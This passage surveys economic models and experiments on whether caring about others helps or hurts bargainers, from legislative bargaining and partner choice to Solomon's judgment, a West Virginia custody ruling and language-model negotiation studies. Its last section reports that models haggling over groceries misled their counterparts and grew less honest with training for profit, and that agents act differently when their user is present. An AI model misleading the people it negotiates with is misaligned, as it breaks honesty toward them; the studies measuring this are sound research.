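The models also assume that each side knows the preferences of the other side's delegate. That is plausible for a politician with a long public record, but less so for an unknown official. Secrecy may even help in some negotiations. *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* found that the party responding to a final offer gains if its delegate's way of deciding is hidden from the other side.

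The best evidence concerns limits on negotiators, not their preferences. Rota-Graziosi cites a 2002 study by Simon Hug and Thomas König of the negotiations that produced the European Union's Amsterdam Treaty. Hug and König found that domestic constraints, such as the need to win a referendum, influenced the outcome as Schelling had predicted. This supports the claim that a negotiator who can't easily concede gets better terms. But countries often have such constraints for reasons other than bargaining, so the study doesn't show that voters deliberately choose negotiators who care less than they do.

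## When caring attracts partners and allies

None of the negotiators discussed so far could choose whom to bargain with. The aid agency has to deal with the armed group because the group controls the road. But many deals need only some of the parties that want to join, so each risks being left out. A party that is easy to satisfy is less likely to be left out, because other parties want it as a partner.

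### Three agencies and one grant

In a 2008 article on altruism and spite, the economist Maria Montero showed that this demand for easy partners can make altruism profitable. She used David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model of legislatures, in which a lottery picks one player to propose a division of some money. The division takes effect if a majority accepts it. If not, a new lottery picks the next proposer. The discount factor δ again measures how much the next round counts. Each player in Montero's model has its own altruistic weight and applies it equally to all the others, as Choate, Weymark and Wiseman (2019) explain in *Partisan strength and legislative bargaining*.

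Suppose a donor will pay a grant of 1 to three aid agencies as soon as two of them agree on how to divide it. Two of the agencies are selfish, and the third puts a weight α of 0.5 on the others' money. Whichever agency proposes a division needs one more vote, so it offers the smallest share that will secure it.

A selfish agency that expects to average X if the talks continue will accept δX. The altruist also minds what a delay costs the other two. If it accepts a share x, its utility is x + α(1 − x), and if it refuses, its utility is δ[X + α(1 − X)]. It therefore accepts when

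x ≥ δX − (1 − δ)α/(1 − α)

The last term is how much less the altruist will accept in order to settle now. With δ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, it equals 0.1. If all three agencies expected the same average share, the altruist would accept a smaller share than the others, so both selfish agencies would approach it first.

This popularity raises what the altruist can expect from another round, so it demands more for its vote. Its demand rises until it equals a selfish partner's. At a δ of 0.9, a proposer must offer either kind of partner 0.27, so the altruist gets no less for its vote than a selfish agency would. It receives that offer more often, however, because a selfish proposer picks it 92 per cent of the time.

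| Discount factor | Altruist's price | Selfish agency's price | How often a selfish proposer picks the altruist | Altruist's average share | Each selfish agency's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.31 | 100% | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 92% | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 53% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Montero found that the most altruistic player earns the most if the players are patient enough, which in this example means δ must be above about 0.86. At 0.8, the altruist is so keen to avoid a delay that it votes for proposals that give it nothing, so it belongs to every majority but gets the smallest share. When δ is 1, delay doesn't hurt anyone, so the altruist has no reason to accept less to avoid it, and altruism doesn't affect the shares.

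To benefit, the altruist also has to be more altruistic than its competitors. If all three agencies had an α of 0.5, each would still average a third. At a δ of 0.9, the only effect would be that proposers gave their partners 0.2 instead of the 0.3 they would have to give selfish partners.

If one of the selfish agencies is removed, the remaining two parties must both agree, and the altruist's average share at a δ of 0.9 falls from 0.41 to 0.09. This is consistent with the earlier Nash result for a party that cares about its counterpart. Greater patience doesn't help, since at a δ of 0.99 the altruist gets only 0.01. In both games, the altruist will accept less than a selfish agency would. A single counterpart keeps the difference, but two selfish agencies competing for the altruist's vote offer it a larger share.

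Fear of exclusion can also lead people who dislike inequality to accept bad terms. *Inequity Aversion May Increase Inequity* (Montero, 2006) applies the same bargaining procedure to such players. Five players divide 1 unit, a proposal needs three votes to pass, and delay costs nothing. If the players are selfish, the proposer keeps 0.6 and pays two partners 0.2 each. If all five dislike having less than others, with Fehr and Schmidt's coefficient a at 0.75, each partner accepts about 0.18, and with extreme aversion only 0.11. The partners dislike the proposer's large share, but they would dislike getting nothing while others divide the money even more. Accepting less doesn't make them more likely to be chosen as partners, because all five players have the same preferences.

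### Concern for one ally

Montero's altruist cares equally about everyone in the negotiation. Choate and colleagues studied a narrower kind of concern. Two of their three legislators belong to the same party, and each puts a weight of α on the other's money. The third legislator is selfish, and the other two put no weight on his money.

With an α of 0.5, each party member counts half of what her colleague gets as a gain to herself. The two members then average 0.43 each and the outsider 0.14, even with perfect patience, when Montero's altruist would have had no advantage. If the outsider proposes, he has to pay one of the party members 0.64 for her vote, because if she refuses, another round may well bring money to her or her colleague. If a party member proposes, she can buy the outsider's vote for 0.14 or her colleague's for 0.29. Her gain from her colleague's share offsets the higher price,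 so she is indifferent between the two, and in equilibrium she picks her colleague three quarters of the time.

Impatience changes who gets the money in a given negotiation. At a δ of 0.75, a party member who proposes keeps the entire sum, and her colleague votes for this despite getting nothing. Both still average 0.41 because they are equally likely to propose.

In this model, a bargainer who wants allies therefore does better by caring about a few people than by caring about everyone. But the concern need not be altruistic, since two selfish politicians with a shared interest would bargain the same way. Choate and colleagues suggest that legislators may want money to go to a colleague's district because it helps their political party win elections.

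### Experiments on choosing partners

In these models, everyone knows who the altruists are. In real life, people usually have to judge potential partners by their behaviour, which gives everyone a reason to behave generously. Roberts (1998) argued in *Competitive altruism* that if people differ in generosity and can choose their partners, generosity may escalate as they compete for partners.

In *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, Barclay and Willer (2007) tested whether people give more when someone can choose between them as partners. Participants played in pairs, and each could give the other any amount from $0 to $10, which the experimenters doubled. A third person then played the same game with one of the two. In one version, the experimenters chose the newcomer's partner at random and did not reveal what the two had given. In another, they revealed the amounts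 but still chose the partner at random. In the last, the newcomer knew the amounts and chose the partner. Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), describing the experiment in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, report that participants gave more when the newcomer could choose, and that an audience alone did not have the same effect.

A later paper, *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022), did not find this extra effect. Participants could pay to help someone or to punish a wrongdoer. They paid more when others could see them, but not significantly more when the others could also choose them as partners. The different rewards for being chosen may explain the different results. Barclay and Willer gave the chosen player new money for a second game, while the later experiment put the chosen player in a trust game, where the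 new partner might hand over nothing.

Generosity did bring rewards in the later experiment. The newcomer was more likely to choose whichever rival had spent more, and that person also received more money in the trust game. This preference was stronger when the money had been spent on helping than on punishing. So a negotiator who gets angry on other people's behalf may attract fewer partners than one who helps them.

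A reputation can also spread by word of mouth. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, participants contributed to a common pot and then sent each other messages about how others had behaved. They contributed more when someone might select them, and contributors sent more honest messages than non-contributors.

The generous participants may not have cared about anyone, since a selfish person who expects a profitable second game also has good reason to be generous in the first. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues saw something similar in chimpanzees. A proposer could offer a responder some of the grapes on a tray, and keep the rest if the responder accepted. When a second proposer competed for the same responder, proposers had a 57 per cent chance of offering more at the end of a session than at the start, compared with 37 per cent when they had no competitor.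 They were also more likely to raise an offer after a rejection than after an acceptance. Over whole sessions, though, proposers were no more generous when they had a competitor, because they started with lower offers.

Among the chimpanzees, the beneficiary of this kind of competition is the responder, who gets each extra grape a proposer sends to win. Debove, André and Baumard (2015), in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans*, note that people who compete for partners in experiments become either over-generous or over-selfish. Presumably the outcome depends on which side has more people to choose from. An altruist gains from her popularity only if the others can't easily match her generosity.

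An altruist may also lose her advantage to people who merely look kind. Sebastian Fehrler and a co-author found that people trusted those who visibly gave to charity, although the donors were not significantly more trustworthy than others. An armed group or a supplier looking for a reliable partner would learn little from such gifts.

Even a sincere altruist may lose partners who were free to choose her. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, presents a mathematical model in which people who can replace their partners give more help that others can see. But they also have less stake in whether a given partner stays healthy and solvent, so they give less help that nobody will notice. On balance, partner choice does more good when relationships are short and when a person can have several good partners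 at once.

### How a visible altruist can come out ahead

Altruism can pay without any choice of partner, if the other side responds to it in the right way. The economists Helmut Bester and Werner Güth showed this in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, which they circulated in 1994 and published in 1998. They assumed that people act rationally on whatever preferences they have, and that preferences spread if the people who have them earn more. In their model, two players each choose how much effort to make. A player who chooses x when the other chooses y earns

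x(ky + m − x)

where m is a fixed positive number and k measures how one player's effort affects the other's earnings. If k is positive, each player's effort also makes the other's more productive. The aid agency and the village co-operative might be in this position if one repairs the road and the other runs trucks on it.

When k = 0.5 and m = 1, a selfish player's best effort is (1 + 0.5y)/2, where y is the other player's effort. Two selfish players therefore each choose 0.667 and earn 0.444. If one of them instead has an α of one third, and the other knows it, the altruist chooses 0.727 because her effort helps him. Her extra effort makes it worthwhile for him to work harder too, so he raises his effort to 0.682. She earns 0.446 and he earns 0.465, both more than the 0.444 they would earn if both were selfish.

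| | Against a selfish player | Against an altruist |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish player earns | 0.444 | 0.465 |
| An altruist with α = 1/3 earns | 0.446 | 0.469 |

An altruist who meets a selfish person earns less than he does, but more than she would if she were selfish too. When she meets another altruist, she also earns more than she would if she were selfish. Altruists therefore earn more on average, whatever the population's mix, and their numbers grow.

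Too much altruism would lose this advantage. Against someone with an α of one third, a player with an α of 1 works so hard that she earns only 0.45. The stable value is

α = k/(2 − k)

which is one third when k is 0.5. Two players with an α of 1 would earn 0.5 each, the best they can do together, but they would lose ground to less altruistic newcomers.

In 2000 Alex Possajennikov extended the result to negative values of k, for which the formula gives a negative α. For example, two crews fishing the same lake each reduce the other's catch. With k at −0.5 and m still at 1, two selfish crews earn 0.160 each. A crew with an α of −0.2 fishes more, and the other cuts back in response. The spiteful crew then earns 0.161 and the selfish one 0.156. Once spite has spread to every crew, each earns 0.156, less than the 0.160 they earned when all were selfish.

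Bester and Güth concluded that whether evolution favours altruism depends on whether more effort by one player makes more effort by the other worthwhile. Whether voters do better with a keen delegate or a reluctant one depends on much the same condition.

### If nobody can see who is altruistic

The altruist in this example gains only because the other player knows she is altruistic and works harder in response. If preferences are hidden and nearly everyone is selfish, the other player expects her to be selfish, so his effort stays at 0.667. She still works harder than a selfish person would, and earns 0.441 instead of the 0.444 a selfish person would earn.

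Selfishness also spreads through a population of altruists when others can't detect it. If everyone has an α of one third, they each choose 0.75 and earn 0.469. A selfish newcomer whom the others mistake for an altruist chooses 0.688 and earns 0.473.

Economists have proved much more general versions of this result. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, reviews work by Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, who found that if nobody can observe preferences, evolution favours people who care only about their own material payoff. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a similar conclusion and found that a small degree of observability does not change it.

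Gamba argues that these results depend on assuming that people have learned exactly how others behave. Her counterexample is a game in which two strangers can build up a sum of money by passing it back and forth. The first player can stop at once, which gives her 1 and the second player nothing. If she passes, the second player can stop and take 2, leaving her with nothing. If he passes too, she can stop, which gives her 3 and him 1, or pass again, which gives her 2 and him 4. The altruists want the largest total, so they always pass.

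Suppose the selfish players believe that others are unlikely to pass. A selfish first player stops immediately and gets 1. She never finds out what the second player would have done, so nothing corrects her belief. A selfish second player likewise takes his 2 and never learns that the altruist would have passed again.

If a fraction q of the population is altruistic and each person is equally likely to play either role, an altruist earns 3q on average and a selfish player earns 0.5 + q. Altruists earn more than selfish players once they make up more than a quarter of the population, even though nobody can recognise them. When half the population is altruistic, altruists average 1.5 and selfish players average 1.

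This advantage would disappear if selfish players experimented even a little. With q at one half, a selfish first player who passed once and then stopped would average 1.5 in that role instead of 1. If she told other selfish people, they would all do the same. Gamba's altruists succeed because selfish people hold a mistaken belief and, by stopping early, don't find out that it is wrong.

Another weakness of Bester and Güth's result is that it assumes each player chooses the best response to the other's preferences. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, also allow players who always take the same action, whatever the other player is like. In the example with k = 0.5, a player who always chose 0.75 would earn 0.469 against the altruists, the same as the altruists earn against each other. Altruism is then no longer the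 only stable strategy.

Working out the best response to another person's preferences takes more thought than repeating one action, and altruism does even worse if that extra thought carries a penalty. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that if people play just one game, even a small penalty favours those who repeat an action. When nobody adjusts to anyone else, visible altruism no longer changes the other side's behaviour, and the only stable action is 0.667, the one selfish players would choose.

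People face many different situations, however, and learning a separate habit for each also takes effort. A single concern for others can guide someone in all of them. In computer simulations, DiGiovanni and colleagues found that if learning a separate rule for each game takes enough effort, evolution again favours either caring or spiteful people, depending on the games they play. A general disposition might therefore survive competition from simple habits. But people in the simulations can still observe each other's preferences, so the results don't show how caring could survive when selfish people can hide their selfishness.

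### Solomon's judgment

Sometimes a caring party needs to convince only one person, the judge who decides the dispute. In the biblical story, two women came before King Solomon, each claiming to be the mother of the same baby. He ordered his men to cut the child in two and give each woman half. One woman begged Solomon to spare the baby and give him to her rival. The other told Solomon to go ahead. He awarded the baby to the woman who had offered to give him up.

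If the two women in the judgment of Solomon had bargained alone, and the rival had been able to threaten the baby, the mother would have given him up because she loved him and wanted to save his life. With Solomon as judge, the same concession won her the child, because he took it as evidence that she was the mother.

Solomon's threat to cut the child in two reveals the mother only if the false claimant doesn't see through it. If she had guessed what he was doing, she would also have begged him to spare the child, and he would have learned nothing. The trick would be even harder to use twice, since everyone who came to court afterwards would know what to say.

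A judge could make the test harder to fake by making a false claim expensive. Suppose the mother would pay up to 100 to keep the baby and the rival only 40. The judge asks the first woman whether the child is hers. If she says no, the second woman gets him. If she says yes, the second woman can either give up her claim or take the child for a payment of 70, and if she takes him, the first woman pays a fine of 5. When the mother is asked first, she says yes and the rival gives up, because the child isn't worth 70 to her. When the rival is asked first, she expects the mother to pay the 70, so she says no to avoid the fine. Either way, the mother gets her child and nobody pays anything.

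This test works only if the mother can pay 70. If she is poor and the rival is rich, the judge may give the child to the wrong woman. The judge must also know roughly how much each woman would pay.

### A custody rule that protects the caring parent

The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia faced a modern version of the problem in *Garska v. McCoy* (1981). Gwendolyn McCoy and Michael Garska, who had never married, both wanted custody of their infant son. McCoy had looked after him since birth. The trial judge awarded custody to Garska, partly because he was better educated and could provide more money.

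The higher court reversed the decision. It held that custody of a very young child should go to the parent who has been the primary caretaker, as long as that parent is fit. To identify the primary caretaker, a court looks at who has handled tasks such as preparing the child's meals, bathing and dressing him, and taking him to the doctor.

The court adopted the rule partly because of its effect on parents who settle out of court. Most parents do, and they negotiate custody and money with a judge's possible decision in mind. The court thought that uncertainty about that decision tempted some parents to threaten a custody fight so they could pay less support. The parent closest to the child would give up almost anything else to avoid the risk of losing him. Justice Richard Neely, who wrote the opinion, called this the "Solomon syndrome".

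Suppose losing the child would be as bad for a mother as losing 200 in money, and she has a 30 per cent chance of losing a trial. She would give up as much as 60 in support to avoid one. A father who doesn't much want custody can still threaten to go to trial so that he pays less support. If a custody rule reduces her risk to 5 per cent, she would give up at most 10. She loves the child as much as before, but the father's threat is much weaker. The child gains too, since he depends on the support she would have given up.

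In Solomon's court, the mother had to give up the child before anyone would side with her. Under the West Virginia rule, a parent doesn't have to sacrifice anything at the time of the dispute, because the court considers years of ordinary care. A parent who merely wants to pay less support is unlikely to have given that care, so it is harder to fake than a plea before a king. But the rule can also overlook real concern, since it doesn't help a parent who loves the child just as much but spent those years working long hours to support the family.

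The court relied on its experience of custody cases rather than a count of such trades, so its opinion is better evidence that judges took the danger seriously than of how common it was. In 2000, West Virginia's legislature replaced the rule with one that divides a child's time between the parents roughly as they had divided the caretaking before. A parent's record of care still counts, but the outcome is less all-or-nothing, so a parent threatened with a custody suit has less to lose.

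## What experiments with people and language models show

A father who threatens to sue for custody so that he can pay less child support exploits the mother's concern for their child. Economists have looked for similar exploitation in the laboratory, where they can control what each side stands to gain and measure how generous people are when they decide alone. More recently, researchers have run bargaining experiments with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

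### Two bargainers and a powerless third person

In *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, Schwaninger (2021) had pairs of students in Vienna bargain over 72 points, worth about €10. Each pair could keep all the points or give some to a third student, who had no say. They could send each other any number of proposed divisions by computer, but could not talk. If they did not agree within two minutes, all three students got nothing.

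The experiment had 144 participants, two thirds of them bargainers, and everyone kept the same role for 20 rounds. Over the last 15 rounds, each bargainer met every other bargainer in their session once, so Schwaninger could see how the same person behaved with generous and selfish partners. Each participant also decided alone how to split 72 points with two others, which showed how much they would give when they didn't need anyone's agreement.

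In the last 15 rounds, the pairs reached agreement in 703 of 720 negotiations. The third person got nothing in 35 per cent of these agreements, exactly a third of the points in about 24 per cent, and hardly ever more. The two bargainers kept equal amounts in 429 (94 per cent) of the 456 agreements that gave the third person something.

A selfish bargainer could have tried to exploit a partner who cared about the third person by keeping 36 points and leaving her to give the third person points from her own 36. This almost never worked. Bargainers made 890 counteroffers that would have raised the third person's share, and 39 per cent of these asked the partner to give up more of the points. Bargainers offered to give up more themselves in only 31, and 21 of those only made the two bargainers' shares equal.

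A selfish partner could still stop the third person from getting anything. The most and the least a bargainer agreed to give differed by 21 points on average, so many people gave nothing with one partner and a third with another. When a caring bargainer gave way, she kept 36 points and the third person got nothing. When she prevailed, her selfish partner got 24 points instead of 36, so her concern for the third person could reduce her partner's share as much as her own.

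More than half of the agreements came in the last ten seconds, as each side waited for the other to give in. Generous bargainers were no more likely than selfish ones to be the one who accepted the final offer. They also made more first offers, and when a first offer gave the third person more, the final deal tended to as well. Making the first offer may have helped generous bargainers, although someone determined to help the third person might both open with a generous proposal and hold out for it.

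### Why a caring bargainer won't pay alone

The straight-line form of altruism does not explain the equal three-way split in these results. A bargainer whose α for the third person is below 1 would rather keep each point than give it away. If her α is above 1, she would give the third person all her points, while a selfish partner would keep his 36.

Schwaninger instead combined the Nash solution with Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion. With three people, a bargainer's utility is

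U = x − (a/2) × (total by which others are ahead) − (b/2) × (total by which others are behind)

where x is her own points. Suppose a and b are both 0.9, and the two bargainers have 36 points each while the third person has none. If she gives him one of her points, the gap between them narrows by 2, which is worth 0.9 to her. But she loses the point and falls behind her partner by 1, which costs her another 0.45. She is worse off by 0.55, so she won't do it.

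If both bargainers give up a point, the third person gains 2 and her gap with him narrows by 3. The narrower gap is worth 1.35 to her, more than the point she loses, so she is willing to give up a point, but only if her partner does too. She would give one up alone only if b were above 1 + a/2, and b is always below 1 in the model.

If the bargainers keep equal amounts, a bargainer with a b above two thirds prefers to give everyone 24 points, and one with a lower b prefers to give the third person nothing. When the two disagree, the Nash solution usually favours the one with the stronger preference. The table pairs a fairly selfish partner, whose b is 0.45, with each of two caring bargainers.

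| Caring bargainer's b | Product of utilities if the two keep 36 each | Product if all three get 24 | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.9 × 23.4 = 653 | 24 × 24 = 576 | The third person gets nothing |
| 0.9 | 27.9 × 19.8 = 552 | 24 × 24 = 576 | All three get 24 |

The model predicts a compromise between these extremes only when the two preferences are about equally strong. This fits the data fairly well, since about 60% of agreements gave the third person either nothing or exactly a third.

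One of the alternatives Schwaninger tested multiplies the three shares together, as in Pollak's example of the married couple. In that model, selfish bargainers do exploit caring ones. If a bargainer who would ideally give everyone 24 points has a selfish partner, she and the third person get 12 each and the partner gets 48. Real bargainers hardly ever agreed to a split like this.

The inequality-aversion model explained 90 per cent of the variation in the third person's share, compared with about 85 per cent for each of two alternatives. Schwaninger estimated each person's b from the same negotiations, so a close fit is not surprising. But the estimates also matched people's choices when they decided alone. On average, b was about 0.38 for those who gave nothing and 0.68 for those who shared equally.

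In this model, a bargainer pays the third person because she dislikes being richer than he is, not because she values his welfare for its own sake. In the experiment, the third person was just another student, an equal three-way split cost each bargainer only about €1.70, and only three of the 20 rounds counted towards their pay. Fairness between the bargainers might matter less if the third person were in serious need. For example, an aid agency that could feed a starving village on its own would probably do so even if another donor refused to pay half.

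### When one side makes a final offer

In a 1998 version of the ultimatum game, Werner Güth and Eric van Damme added a powerless third player, and the proposer suggested a three-way division. According to Schwaninger, most pairs agreed on an equal three-way split in the early rounds. Later, proposers learned to use their power, and responders cared mostly about their own share and less about the third player's.

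The economists Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels concluded from such results that a selfish bargainer can exploit a caring one as long as the caring one gets her fair share, a third of the total. An experiment with free bargaining in Vienna did not support this conclusion.

The same preferences might explain both results. Suppose a proposer offers to keep 48 of 72 points, give the responder 24 and leave the third player with nothing. If the responder's a and b are both 0.9, her utility from accepting is

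24 − 0.45 × 24 − 0.45 × 24 = 2.4

An altruistic party who can only accept or reject an offer accepts it, because she gains nothing by rejecting it. In Schwaninger's game, she could make her own proposal and let the clock run, which would put pressure on both parties. Whether a selfish partner can exploit her may therefore depend more on whether she can make a counteroffer than on how much she cares.

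The effect of altruism also depends on whether both bargainers must agree before the third person gets any money. Schwaninger describes an experiment by Panchanathan and colleagues (2013) in which two people separately decided how much to give the same recipient. Thirty-six per cent of participants made up for the other giver's selfishness, so a selfish person could leave the giving to them. Another 13 per cent made their gift conditional on the other's, and 51 per cent did not react to what the other gave.

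Requiring agreement protects a caring person from this, but it can hurt the recipient. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou (2010) studied pairs whose members always received equal amounts. A third person got more, on average, when the experimenters averaged the pair's proposals than when the pair had to agree. A selfish member can block a gift if agreement is required, but can only reduce it if the proposals are averaged.

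Outsiders may do even worse when bargainers choose their partners. Schwaninger notes that groups that form their own majorities give outsiders less than the pairs he assigned did, possibly because selfish people are more likely to join a majority. If so, the demand for altruistic partners in Montero's model may not always help the people those partners care about.

### Caring about the counterpart

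Many negotiations involve several issues, so the two sides can gain by trading one for another. Suppose the aid agency and the village co-operative are negotiating over early delivery and advance payment. Early delivery is worth 6 to the agency and 2 to the co-operative, and advance payment is worth 2 to the agency and 6 to the co-operative. If they compromise halfway on both, each gets 4. If the agency gets early delivery and the co-operative gets advance payment, each gets 6.

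Two considerate negotiators may settle for the compromise and miss the better deal if they both concede too soon. But if each also insists on getting at least 5, they have to reject the compromise and keep looking. Two selfish negotiators might hold out just as firmly, but each has less reason to find out what the other needs.

A 2000 meta-analysis by Carsten De Dreu, Laurie Weingart and Seungwoo Kwon found that negotiators who cared about both sides' results achieved better joint results than selfish ones, but only when they resisted yielding. But a better joint result does not necessarily mean a better bargaining position. For example, a side that gets 3 out of a total of 12 does worse than it would have with an even split of 8.

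*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) reports that Barry and Friedman (1998) found agreeableness to be a disadvantage when the two sides had only a fixed sum to divide, but not when they could create joint gains. Concern for the counterpart cannot enlarge a fixed sum. The finding agrees with the Nash calculation for a party that cares about its counterpart. But agreeableness, a trait associated with being kind and cooperative, is only a rough measure of altruism. An agreeable person may concede because she dislikes conflict, even if she cares little about how much money the other side gets.

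### Language models told to be greedy, fair or selfless

An experimenter can instruct a language model to act selflessly. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told models to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them play an ultimatum game over $10. The proposer could make a new offer after each rejection, but if the responder rejected five offers, neither player got anything.

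The main experiment consisted of 2,700 games with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two fair players always reached a deal. Greedy proposers kept 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average, although the researchers had expected at least 70 per cent. They suspect that the greedy proposers kept less because developers train models to be cooperative, but they did not test models without this training.

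They then tested newer models in ten games for each pairing. The table gives each player's average payoff per game in dollars, with the proposer's first. The models in these games had no special instructions about how to reason.

| Model | Greedy proposer, fair responder | Greedy proposer, selfless responder | Selfless proposer, greedy responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.00, 5.00 | 9.00, 1.00 | 0, 10.00 |
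| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.00, 5.00 | 8.50, 1.50 | 0, 10.00 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 7.40, 2.60 | 6.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 0 |

With Claude and Gemini, greedy players took nearly everything from selfless players but only half from fair ones. In Claude's games, the selfless responder accepted $1 at once, while the fair responder turned down four offers averaging about $2.50 before the greedy proposer offered $5 in the last round.

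Two selfless players had trouble reaching an agreement. In Claude's games, the proposer offered the entire $10 and the responder refused it until the fifth round. Gemini's selfless players failed to agree in half of their games. Pollak considered such "excessive altruism" unimportant in marriages, but a prompt can easily create it in a language model.

The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, often failed to act as its role required. When it played a selfless proposer facing a greedy responder, seven of the ten games ended without a deal, and the proposer kept all the money in the other three. When the researchers told Gemini to consider both players' beliefs, desires and intentions before each move, its greedy proposers took $5.50 from selfless responders instead of $8.50. With Claude, the same instructions reduced the amount only from $9 to $8.90.

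These games show more about following instructions than about having a preference. The same Claude model kept $9 when told to be greedy and gave away $10 when told to be selfless, and its users could change its behaviour again by rewriting a sentence, whereas a parent cannot so easily stop caring about a child. This difference matters less to someone who uses a model as a negotiator, because a selfless instruction can lose them money whether or not the model cares about anyone, than it does for Frank's argument that dispositions make refusals credible. A counterpart has little reason to trust a disposition that the model's user can remove.

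### Concessions without concern for the counterpart

A model may concede a great deal without being told to be selfless. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with the 2024 models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The researchers told the models to make as much money as possible and paid the people according to their gains.

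They also tested Bayesian agents, programs written for this game that estimate how much the other players value each chip and revise the estimates after every response. The table gives the results for games with three colours of chip.

| Players | Share of the maximum total gain | Proposer's gain per accepted trade | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
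| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o's groups gained about as much in total as the human groups, but its proposers kept much less from each trade. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and many said they had tried to be fair. The Bayesian agents asked for more, and other players often rejected their offers, but the agents still gained the most overall.

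Generous offers did not reduce GPT-4o's total because each group contained only players of the same kind. Whatever a proposer gave up went to another GPT-4o player, and the proposer could get it back when the others made offers. A GPT-4o player might have done much worse against Bayesian agents, but Qian and colleagues did not mix the groups.

The researchers suggest that training on cooperative conversations may have made the models concede, but they did not test this. The pattern varied between models. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered to trade one chip for one chip about 90 per cent of the time and rarely proposed a trade at a loss.

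*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides a better reason not to treat concessions as evidence of kindness. In its experiments, five models haggled over the price of groceries. When the buyer and seller knew each other's reservation value, they divided the gains almost equally, with the buyer getting 50 to 56 per cent.

When only the seller knew both reservation values, the buyer got most of the gains, although game theory predicted that the seller would. The buyer's share was 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 69 for Claude Opus 4.7, 66 for GPT-5.2, 59 for GPT-5.5 and 58 for Qwen3.5-9B. When only the buyer knew both values, the seller got between 62 and 68 per cent. The better-informed side made concessions towards the other side's ambitious opening demands.

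An altruist might also let its counterpart have most of the gains, but these models tried to mislead their counterparts too. Another model rated the better-informed side's honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The models were therefore more likely to be bad at bargaining than generous. Further training to earn more money made them better bargainers but less honest. When the researchers trained buyers and sellers together, the two sides gained less in total than untrained models had.

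Experiments with human representatives raised the possibility that people bargain harder for someone else because they care about that person. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations with eight models from the GPT-5.6, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Models negotiating for a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average when the user, played by another model, took part. The gain disappeared if the user gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", so it probably came from what the user said and not from the models caring more about a user who was present.

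### Settings for warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and Curhan propose a more precise way to vary a negotiator's personality. Experimenters would set a language model's warmth and dominance separately, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and run negotiations between models with every combination of settings. Warmth is attention to the counterpart and the relationship, and dominance is how strongly the negotiator pursues its own interests. Experimenters could then test De Dreu and colleagues' finding directly by giving a model both high concern for the other side and high resistance to yielding.

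Vaccaro and Curhan have not yet run these experiments, but they describe related results that Vaccaro and other colleagues published in 2026. In a competition, participants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmer negotiators did better on every main measure, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves.

This finding does not necessarily conflict with Barry and Friedman's result for fixed sums, because a negotiator can be friendly without giving anything away. A model can also write warm messages without having a positive α. The warm instructions may also have been better in other ways, so the competition does not show that warmth alone caused the better results.

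The settings may be hard to interpret. Raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and the same setting may produce different behaviour in different models. Vaccaro and Curhan also warn that a model's displays of warmth need not correspond to a human negotiator's stable dispositions.

### Threats against a third party

The ultimatum, chip-trading and grocery games give neither player any way to threaten a bystander, so they can't show whether a model would pay to protect someone, or whether a counterpart who knew this would make more threats. In Schwaninger's game, the third person could miss out on a gift, but nobody could take anything he already had. Ransom records involve real threats, but they don't measure how much the people who paid cared about the hostages.

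An experimenter could create a mild threat by setting aside €10 for a child who has lost their home and letting one player pay €1 to cancel the donation. He demands money from a second player in return for not cancelling. If the second player values each euro the child receives at half a euro of her own (α = 0.5) and is certain that he will cancel unless she pays, she will pay up to €5. If she thinks there is only a one in five chance that he would cancel, she will pay up to €1.

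Measuring the second player's generosity before the game would show whether more generous people pay more. Telling the first player the result in only half of the games would show whether he makes more threats when he knows how generous she is. Language models could play the same game thousands of times, but a model that paid might only be imitating a kind character.
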